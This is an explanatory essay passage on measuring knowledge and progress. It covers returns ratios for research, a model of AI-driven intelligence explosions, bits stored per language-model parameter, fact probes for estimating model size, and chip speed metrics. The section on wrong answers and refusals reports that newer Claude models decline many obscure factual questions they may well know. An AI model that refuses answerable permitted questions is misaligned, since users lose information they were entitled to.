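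These results are good evidence that the numbers of papers and concepts can grow at different rates, but Milojević does not equate concepts with knowledge. A mathematician who proves a conjecture that colleagues have discussed for a century might need no new phrase for the title, while a new name for an old method counts as a new concept because the count does not merge synonyms. Since every batch is the same size, the count measures how varied a period's research is, not how much people have learned so far.

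Other researchers have used citations. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (2021) calculated an index of knowledge from the network of references between papers. In most disciplines the index grew almost linearly between 1970 and 2020, while the number of papers grew much faster. The linear growth depends on how the index is scaled. The exponential of the index would rank disciplines and dates in the same order, but it would grow roughly exponentially. Without a reason to prefer one version, only the rankings are meaningful. For instance, biology had the highest index, although medicine had the most papers.

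Patents seem closer to the know-how in Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations because they cover inventions. But a patent is a legal right, so the number that inventors apply for depends on the law as well as on what they discover. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that a change in patent law can change the count when research has hardly changed. They also point out that economists sometimes use patents to measure research effort and sometimes to measure its results. Patent counts omit manufacturing methods that firms keep secret, even though these methods add to society's ability to make chips.

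### Productivity as a measure of knowledge

Economists most often use total factor productivity as a proxy for know-how. It is the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If a country produces more this year with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen, possibly because its technology improved.

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, hours of work by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent. An economist who gives labor a weight of two-thirds and capital a weight of one-third will attribute 2 percentage points of the growth to them and the remaining 1 point to productivity. An economist who uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will attribute 2.2 points to labor and capital and 0.8 to productivity, and so will find a fifth less technological progress in the same economy.

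The weights are one of several choices that Erdil and colleagues list. The answer also depends on how much of the growth an economist credits to better-educated workers, and on how reliable the output figures are, which is disputed for China. Some models subtract the effect of people and capital moving to where they are more useful. The remainder then grows more slowly, so research appears to achieve less.

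Productivity has a practical advantage over papers and patents because it measures what people can do with their knowledge. But it covers the whole economy, so a better way to run a supermarket may raise it without helping anyone design a chip. It also has the same problem of scale, because if productivity doubles, an economist still has to decide whether people know twice as much or have added only one more unit to what they knew.

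### Research effort and Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided counting knowledge by comparing the growth of a technology with the research that went into it. In the 2017 working paper version, they answer the question "What are the units of ideas?" by defining an idea as whatever raises productivity, A, by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Moravec's V = exp(W) has the same form. Bloom and colleagues call their definition just a convenient one, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

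Their starting point is an idea production function, an equation for how researchers produce new ideas. In its simplest form it is

(1/A) dA/dt = αS.

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. On the right, S is the number of researchers and α is research productivity, or the number of ideas per researcher. Many models of economic growth treat α as constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Moravec made the same assumption for people working without help from machines.

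In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that US history contradicts this. Far more people were doing research than before, yet the economy was growing no faster. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall follows directly from the rise in effort, and slower growth in the economy's productivity accounts for the remaining factor of less than 2.

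An average for the whole economy might hide fields where research remained as productive as ever, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. The best-known case is Moore's law in its original sense, which describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A doubling about every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 per cent a year, and they treat that rate as steady from 1971 to 2014.

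To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Without this step, a general rise in salaries would look like more research. Dividing by the wage also gives less weight to less talented recruits, provided firms pay them less.

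Research effort rose by a factor of 18 while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The size of the fall depends on which spending one counts, from a factor of 8 on the most conservative measure to 26 on the broadest measure for the whole industry. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives 352, but those firms started very small, with Intel accounting for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

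Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may have helped chip makers, but this would have raised their measured productivity, so it cannot explain a fall. Undercounting early research would be a more serious error, because it would exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues included firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild, to limit this error. Measured effort also rose 18-fold, so even a good deal of missing data would not overturn the result.

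These figures can test the version of Kurzweil's model in which resources for computing, N, also grow. Eliminating W from that model gives (1/V) dV/dt = cN, so the percentage growth rate of computing speed should rise in proportion to N. This is the idea production function with constant research productivity. If N means research effort, an 18-fold increase should have raised the growth rate from 35 to 630 per cent a year, and the transistor count of a chip would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014. The test is not exact, because Kurzweil's N was broader than research spending and his V was speed rather than a count of transistors, but those differences can't easily explain such a wide gap.

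The same data count against Moravec's V = exp(W) if researchers each add knowledge at a constant rate. One could describe the data by saying that each researcher now adds less knowledge, or that each adds as much as ever but a unit of knowledge improves chips by a smaller percentage. Choosing between these descriptions would again require a unit for knowledge.

### The returns ratio

Jones proposed a more flexible equation, which Erdil and colleagues write as

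(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ.

I is research effort and θ is a constant. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, progress less than doubles because some repeat others' work.

Suppose that effort and technology both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas must exactly cancel the growth in effort. That requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. The returns ratio, r, is λ/β, which under these conditions equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In other words, r is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort grows at a steady rate,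 the cumulative total grows at that rate too.)

The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for Moore's law. Chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, or 21.5 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. The value of r would be about 7 with their most conservative measure of effort, and about 2.5 with the figures for Intel and AMD alone.

The ratio also gives a definition of W that does not depend on computers, which Moravec's equations lacked. If W is the total research effort that has gone into a technology, in researcher-years, and none of it is duplicated, then V is proportional to W^r, so the exponent a in V = W^a is the returns ratio. If computers took over the research, at a rate proportional to V, chips with an r of 5 would follow dV/dt ∝ V^1.8, compared with Moravec's exponent of 2. An 18-fold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible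 with a singularity in these equations, even though it sounds like evidence against one.

Each doubling of cumulative research takes less time than the last only if r is above 1. If r is 2, a doubling makes computers four times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, which the faster computers finish in half the time the last one took. If r is 1, computers become twice as fast and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Applying this to chips assumes that machines could do everything chip researchers do, including running experiments and building factories, and that r would stay the same far beyond the range of the data.

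The ratio r does not depend on the units because it compares doublings. Going from 1 billion transistors to 2 billion is one doubling, and so is going from 1,000 million to 2,000 million. The same is true of researcher-years and researcher-months. But measuring a different quantity does change r. Someone who tracked the square of chip density would find twice as many doublings and an r of 10. For a feedback loop, the relevant quantity is how much research the improved machines can do.

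The right measure is not always obvious. Erdil and colleagues discuss Stockfish, a chess program that programmers have improved steadily since 2013. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. The zero point is arbitrary, so doubling a rating has no clear meaning. Erdil and colleagues instead measure how much less computing the program needs to play at a fixed level. They generally advise choosing a measure that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did.

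The ratio is also easier to estimate than its parts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, starts from an estimated r of about 1.25 for software. It assumes that λ is 0.4, which makes the exponent for difficulty 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. A different assumption about λ would have changed the exponent but not r.

Measuring research effort is still difficult. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for which good data exist, but the price fell because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. For a chess program, one could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.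 This is probably more because the records are short and noisy than because the research was useless, but it means that many estimates of r should have wide margins of error.

### Two ratios for AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies returns ratios to AI systems that help develop better AI. It examines when such systems could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of computers and human researchers stays fixed.

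Earlier models treated research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. The new model divides AI research into many tasks. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, which is narrower than the usual meaning. "Efficiency" is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Improvement at a task an AI could already do counts as efficiency.

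Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. For example, if people must do a tenth of the tasks, and extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, research can go at most ten times as fast as people could manage alone. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more tasks without being able to do more work in total.

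Each condition is that a returns ratio exceeds 1. In the model, efficiency and capability both depend on an overall level of AI technology, A, which Tadepalli says "has no natural units". Efficiency is proportional to A^η, while β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Replacing A with its square would halve both η and β, so data cannot determine either exponent alone. But halving both leaves the efficiency ratio, λη/β, unchanged. The capability ratio is unaffected for the same reason.

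The calculation for efficiency needs only two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or by a factor of about 2.5. This is a weighted average of four published estimates, which differ more than tenfold. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022, grows at 0.86 a year, or by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two rates is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The minimum needed to keep progress from slowing is 2.

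A result this close to 1 depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If research effort includes the computing that companies use for experiments, it grows at about 1.15 a year and the ratio falls to 0.8. If it is measured by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, it grows by only about 23 per cent a year and the ratio rises to about 4.4. Tadepalli reports both growth rates but bases the main estimate on staff at the leading companies.

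The capability ratio requires more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, which grows at a rate of 1.93 a year. Only the growth that comes from better software counts, an estimated 46 per cent. Multiplying that part by 1.31 gives 1.16, the rate at which the share of work that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli then divides this by research growth, 0.86, and by 0.39, which reflects how far work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. With less rounding, the answer is 3.45.

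Several of these inputs are weak. The factor of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives 0.52, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.4. The figure of 0.39 is based on a value used in *GATE*, because no direct estimate exists. If work on one task could not make up for work on another at all, that figure would be 1, and the ratio would be about 1.35. The capability ratio stays above 1 with either change alone, but not with both.

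To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values, calculated both ratios, and repeated this 200,000 times.

| | Main estimate | Range holding 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49 per cent is the share of draws that met both conditions, and it depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. The efficiency ratio is almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest change in its central value would move the share noticeably. Tadepalli points out that the share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A probability would also have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could be one of the main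 limits on AI research, and assumes that some tasks will always need people.

The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is firmer. The efficiency ratio was lower in 80 per cent of draws. That comparison does not depend on how fast research effort grows, because both ratios are divided by the same growth rate. It still depends on the estimates of efficiency growth, which account for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all the other inputs combined. The data also come from different periods, since the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures begin in late 2022.

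## Measuring the facts an AI system knows

Factual knowledge is easier to measure than society's know-how. One can ask a system questions and count the correct answers, or measure its knowledge in bits, a unit from information theory that does not depend on how one divides knowledge into pieces. The first large project to fill a computer with general knowledge counted statements instead.

### Assertions entered by hand

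Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its staff wrote assertions in a formal language, for example that people stay dead once they die, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, and much less because of its method of reasoning. They planned for people to enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading.

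In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million assertions, most of them written by hand, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Rules and assertions are not quite the same, but Cyc had passed its target many times over and still could not learn by reading text instead of having people enter the knowledge.

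Counting assertions also treats them as equal, even though some add less knowledge than others. If a program already has "every dog is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal", adding "every dog is an animal" raises the count by one, although the program could have deduced it from the other two.

### Human memory in bits

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fact that picks out one of n equally likely possibilities contains log2 n bits, so picking out one of four takes 2 bits and one of eight takes 3.

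The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured human memory in this unit. His *How Much do People Remember?* (1986) drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) describes the method. The experimenters tested people minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. To allow for lucky guesses, they often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the time people had spent studying.

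Converting test scores into bits matters because a small advantage over guessing represents little information. Suppose people who have seen the material get 75 per cent of true-or-false questions right, while people who haven't get 50 per cent. The first group has retained only about 0.19 bits per question, because a quarter of their answers are wrong and they cannot tell which.

Landauer found that people remembered about two bits per second, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Merkle's estimate of the lifetime total is somewhat more than 10^9 bits, which is probably accurate to within a factor of ten. As a check, two bits per second for sixteen waking hours a day over 70 years comes to 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes.

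Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. Merkle cites counts of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each of which might hold a few bits. So people demonstrably remember at least ten thousand times less than a count of their synapses suggests. The experiments did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle, and Landauer stated the limits in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

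### How much information a fact contains

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of an institution's founding year. Someone who knows only that the year lies in a range of about 500 years gains log2 500, or about 9, bits by learning it. Someone who already knows that the institution is less than 75 years old gains only about 6. The information in a fact therefore depends on what the learner already knows, and a fact that the learner can deduce carries none.

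Measuring knowledge in bits also counts partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed 500 possible years down to ten equally likely ones has gained 5.6 of the 9 bits needed to identify the year. If it has to name one year, it will be right one time in ten, so a benchmark that counts correct answers would give it a very low score even though it has most of the information.

### Two bits per parameter

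A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Measuring how many bits each parameter can hold requires knowing exactly how much information the training data contain, which nobody knows for internet text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2025) solved this problem by using short biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's attributes at random and generated the biographies from them.

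| Attribute | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The names add a little more. If 10 million people each have a different name from a list of 160 million, recording which names occur takes at least 4 bits per person.

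After training, Allen-Zhu and Li measured the probability the model gave each correct value. If it gives the right birth city a probability of one half, it still lacks one bit, so it has learned 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. The sum of these amounts is the total the model has stored. They repeated this for models of many sizes and for up to 20 million invented people, and found that the total levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

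The models reached this level only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could answer questions about the stored facts. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a whole sequence carried 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory.

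As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the amount that a model memorized rose and then leveled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, equal to the information in about 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

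The gap between 2 and 3.6 may partly reflect what each team counted. The models in the first experiment also had to learn the English sentences around the facts, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts.

### What a trillion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10^12 bits, or 250 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 450 gigabytes. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the largest models in the first experiment had under a billion parameters, and those in the random-data experiment had at most 20 million.

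At the lower rate, a model with half a billion parameters could hold the 10^9 bits that Landauer's method gives for a human lifetime. No model of that size comes close to an adult's abilities, so the number of bits a model stores is a poor measure of competence by itself.

Capacity also doesn't show how much a model knows. Every biography in the first experiment was false, and the random sequences were meaningless, but both used up capacity just as true statements would. Hardly anyone would want to ask a model for a nine-digit passport number, yet it carries about 30 bits, more than three founding years combined.

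The training data affects how much of the capacity goes to useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and showed models each useful fact 100 times, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to a website's name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. With 1,000 exposures and no marker, the loss was a factor of 1.3.

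Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters, and so a capacity of 14 billion bits, could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. By their estimate, these texts contain at most 20.5 billion words. The estimate of what the model could hold is right only if a word carries less than 0.7 bits of fact on average, and nobody has measured that average.

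### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Many AI companies do not publish how many parameters their models have. In April 2026 Bojie Li proposed using the obscure facts that a model can state to estimate how many parameters it would need. Unless otherwise noted, the figures here are from Li's revised version from that summer.

Li assembled 1,400 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 were about computer scientists, and the rest came from Li and earlier versions of the test. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using a ladder of six reference models. Each question went into the tier of the first model on the ladder that could answer it, or into the seventh tier if none could.

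| Tier | Parameters of the reference model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | undisclosed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
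| 7 | none | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly in each tier, averaged over the seven tiers. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as zero. Li tested 93 open models, whose size is public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the line that fits their scores best is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log10 N.

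A model with 100 billion parameters should therefore score about 56 per cent, and one with a trillion about 72 per cent. The fit has an R² of 0.91, so differences in size account for 91 per cent of the variation in scores.

Converting scores back into sizes magnifies the errors. Each tenfold increase in size adds only 15.9 points, so a model that scores 8 points above the line will look about three times as large as it is. Li's 90 per cent range is therefore a factor of 3.2 in either direction. GPT-5.5's score of 82.6 per cent gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The line has little support for models that large, because only two of the models used to check it have about a trillion parameters or more.

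Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range that lowers R². The typical error in estimating size differed much less in Li's April data, at 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

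Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with facts about invented people provide better evidence that the amount a model can store depends on its total number of parameters. Their models with 32 experts used just 8.8 per cent of their parameters at a time, but ordinary models with the same total had only 1.3 times their capacity.

### Recall has not improved at a given size

Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Other researchers had proposed a "Densing Law", by which the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark performance halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, the scores of models of a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent range of −0.04 to 0.33.

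Developers' published scores on other benchmarks showed a different pattern. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers. The slope for Li's own questions differs slightly from the one above because the set of models is different.

| Test | Open models | R² with size | Monthly gain at a fixed size (points) |
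|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the result on Li's April data by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out the open reference models, and changing the scoring. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every test, far below the Densing Law's prediction.

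However, the result does not rule out slow progress. The top of Li's range is a gain of 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year. Without such progress, a model on Li's line would need nearly 1.8 times as many parameters to gain 4 points. So the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall could be falling by over 40 per cent a year without Li's test detecting it.

### Whether facts can be compressed

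Li explains the flat trend by arguing that facts are incompressible. A better training method can teach a model a general procedure for solving equations, but the model has to store the founding year of a town in Maine because no procedure will produce it.

This is correct about bits, but it sets only a loose limit on parameters. If each of the 1,400 answers carried 9 bits, they would total 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold. A developer who trained a tiny model on exactly these questions could get a nearly perfect score. The method works because the questions are a sample of a vast number of equally obscure facts, and a model presumably knows about the same share of the rest as it does of the sample.

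Storage could also become more efficient. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits of information, and the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment held 2 bits per parameter. In principle, a better method could store up to four times as many facts in the same parameters. The flat trend suggests that developers have not found such a method or have not looked for one, though one could still exist.

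Training data matter as well. Li compared models' knowledge of places and institutions with traffic to those entities' English Wikipedia pages and found a correlation of 0.77 for the 78 questions with traffic data. Models' knowledge of a particular fact seems to depend on how often the training text states it. For the most prominent entities, models answered 73 per cent of the questions about names but only 47 per cent of those about founding years. People writing about a famous bridge use its name but only occasionally mention its opening year. A developer could raise a model's score without adding parameters by including more text about founding years.

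Such effects can be large for individual models. Based on their scores, Li's line gives Nemotron-70B an estimated size of about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, an estimated size of about 18 billion. The smaller model therefore appears 27 times as large as the bigger one. Li suspects that the later stages of training are responsible, partly because they affect how readily each model refuses to answer.

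The choice of questions also affects the estimates. In the three hardest tiers, 43 per cent of the original questions were about computer scientists. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognized 45 per cent of those with distinctive names but only 23 per cent of those with common East Asian names. Some of these questions had no clear answer because several researchers shared a name. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 faulty questions, about 9 per cent of the April version. Li later removed 89, which changed the estimates for the leading models by less than 5 per cent.

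### Wrong answers and refusals

Models differ widely in how often they guess instead of refusing when they lack the answer to a question. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer at least 98 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude models gave a wrong answer in an average of 11 per cent of such cases and refused in the rest.

A model's score can understate what it knows if it refuses to answer some questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. The refusal rate in the fifth tier rose from 15 per cent for the older model to 85 per cent for the newer one. Estimating size from the scores alone would make the newer model more than 20 times smaller. Li thinks it more likely that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much but refuses to answer, though this cannot be confirmed from the answers alone.

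One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, so that guessing no longer improves the score. Li calculated how this would change the estimated sizes of two models.

| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 with no penalty, and slightly smaller than Opus 4.7 with a heavy penalty. The line fits the open models about equally well in every row, so the fit is not a strong reason to prefer any one row.

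The April version used a penalty of one point. Contrary to the paper's description, its code also raised negative tier scores to zero. This helped small models, which guess often, and so flattened the line, making a high score correspond to a much larger model. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed this step and the faulty questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They did not consider the lower figure reliable either. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and dropped the penalty in the revision.

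Other tests of factual recall score answers differently. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average, to combine the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer.

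Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 questions out of 100. One guesses at the rest and gets 5 of them right, and the other abstains. The guesser scores higher on plain accuracy, 55 to 50, but lower under the scoring methods of SimpleQA Verified (55 to 67) and AA-Omniscience (10 to 50). These two methods are more useful to someone who needs to rely on the answers, but they mix how much a model knows with how well it recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

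### What search tools change

A model that can search the web may be able to answer a question without having stored the fact. A small model could find the founding year of Eliot, Maine, on the town's Wikipedia page, and its answer would show that it can search and read. Li therefore left out scores obtained with search when comparing benchmarks. Li also took the low scores in the seventh tier, where no model got more than about 28 per cent right, as a sign that the models were not secretly looking answers up.

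Whether to allow search depends on what the test is for. Someone choosing a system for checking facts should test it with search turned on, since that is how it will be used. But the result will depend on the quality of the search engine and on what is online, so it can't be used to estimate how much the model has stored. A test without search shows what the model's parameters contain, including the knowledge it relies on when nothing prompts it to search.

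### How far factual knowledge tracks capability

Larger models generally know more and perform better on other tasks, so factual recall is a rough guide to capability among models released at about the same time. Over time, models also improve in ways that add little to recall. Li estimates that a year of progress at a fixed model size adds about 24 points on GPQA Diamond but only one or two on obscure facts. A forecaster who tracked only recall would therefore miss most of the improvement.

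*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment that produced this separation. Its models pass information through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. When trained on invented biographies, they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the same as models without looping.

However, looping greatly improved performance on nested arithmetic problems. At the hardest level, a model with two layers solved 7.5 per cent of the problems, while a model that ran two layers six times solved 78 per cent. An ordinary model with twelve separate layers, which used about as much computation as the looped model, solved 35 per cent. Looping did not let models store more facts, but it made them much better at combining what they had learned.

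Commercial models show similar gaps. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computing on hard problems, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored only about one point higher than GPT-5.5 on Li's questions. Extended reasoning added an average of 2.3 points across the 30 models that Li tested with and without it. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all in the hardest tier, as expected if reasoning can help a model retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

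A less capable model can even score higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, scored 62.2 per cent on Li's questions, while Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scored 61.9. Yet Li had Opus 4.8 do the planning, programming, experiments and writing for the revised paper, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have done. Refusals probably explain much of this result, since Li found that later Opus models decline to answer far more often than earlier ones.

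## What measures of hardware speed count

Chip makers publish the speed of every product, but a chip's speed depends on the kind of number it works with. Blackwell Ultra, one of the NVIDIA chips that AI companies buy most, can perform anywhere from 1.3 trillion to 15,000 trillion operations a second.

### From clock rates to operations per dollar

A processor with a clock rate of 2 gigahertz takes two billion steps a second, but the clock rate doesn't measure how much work it does in each step. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in specialized units called tensor cores. The cloud company Verda calculates peak speed as the number of tensor cores, times the clock rate, times the operations each core performs per instruction. The Blackwell Ultra chip has 640 tensor cores, so if its clock ran at 2 gigahertz, each core would need to perform nearly 2,000 operations per step to reach the chip's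 rated speed for 16-bit numbers. A processor with the same clock rate that did one operation per step would be more than a million times slower.

Engineers have also compared computers by how many millions of instructions they execute per second, or MIPS. An instruction is a single command, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. Some instructions do more than others. A processor with no instruction for multiplication can work out 12 × 7 by adding 12 seven times. It executes more instructions than a processor that multiplies directly, so it may have a higher MIPS figure and still finish later.

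FLOP/s avoids this problem by counting arithmetic operations instead of commands. It leaves out everything else a computer does, including fetching the numbers from memory.

Dividing speed by price lets buyers compare one expensive chip with several cheap ones. NVIDIA's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

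The choice of unit can change a long-run trend considerably. The research group AI Impacts reports that since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOP/s per dollar about every 7.7 years. Over 50 years, the first rate multiplies performance per dollar by ten billion and the second by about three million.

### One scale for clerks and computers

A record of computing speed that begins before electronic computers needs a scale that covers both clerks with pencils and microchips. The economist William Nordhaus converted every method of computing into standard operations per second. A standard operation is a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, so the scale measures results regardless of the method used.

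The weights given to addition and multiplication matter because machines do not speed up both equally. Suppose a clerk takes 7 seconds to add two numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them, while an early computer takes 0.001 and 0.002 seconds. The computer is then about 14,000 times as fast on a job with seven additions and one multiplication, but 29,000 times as fast on a job with one of each.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard. The higher figure is 45 times the lower one, a gap equal to less than nine years of improvement at 55 per cent a year, the average rate Nordhaus calculated for the period since 1940.

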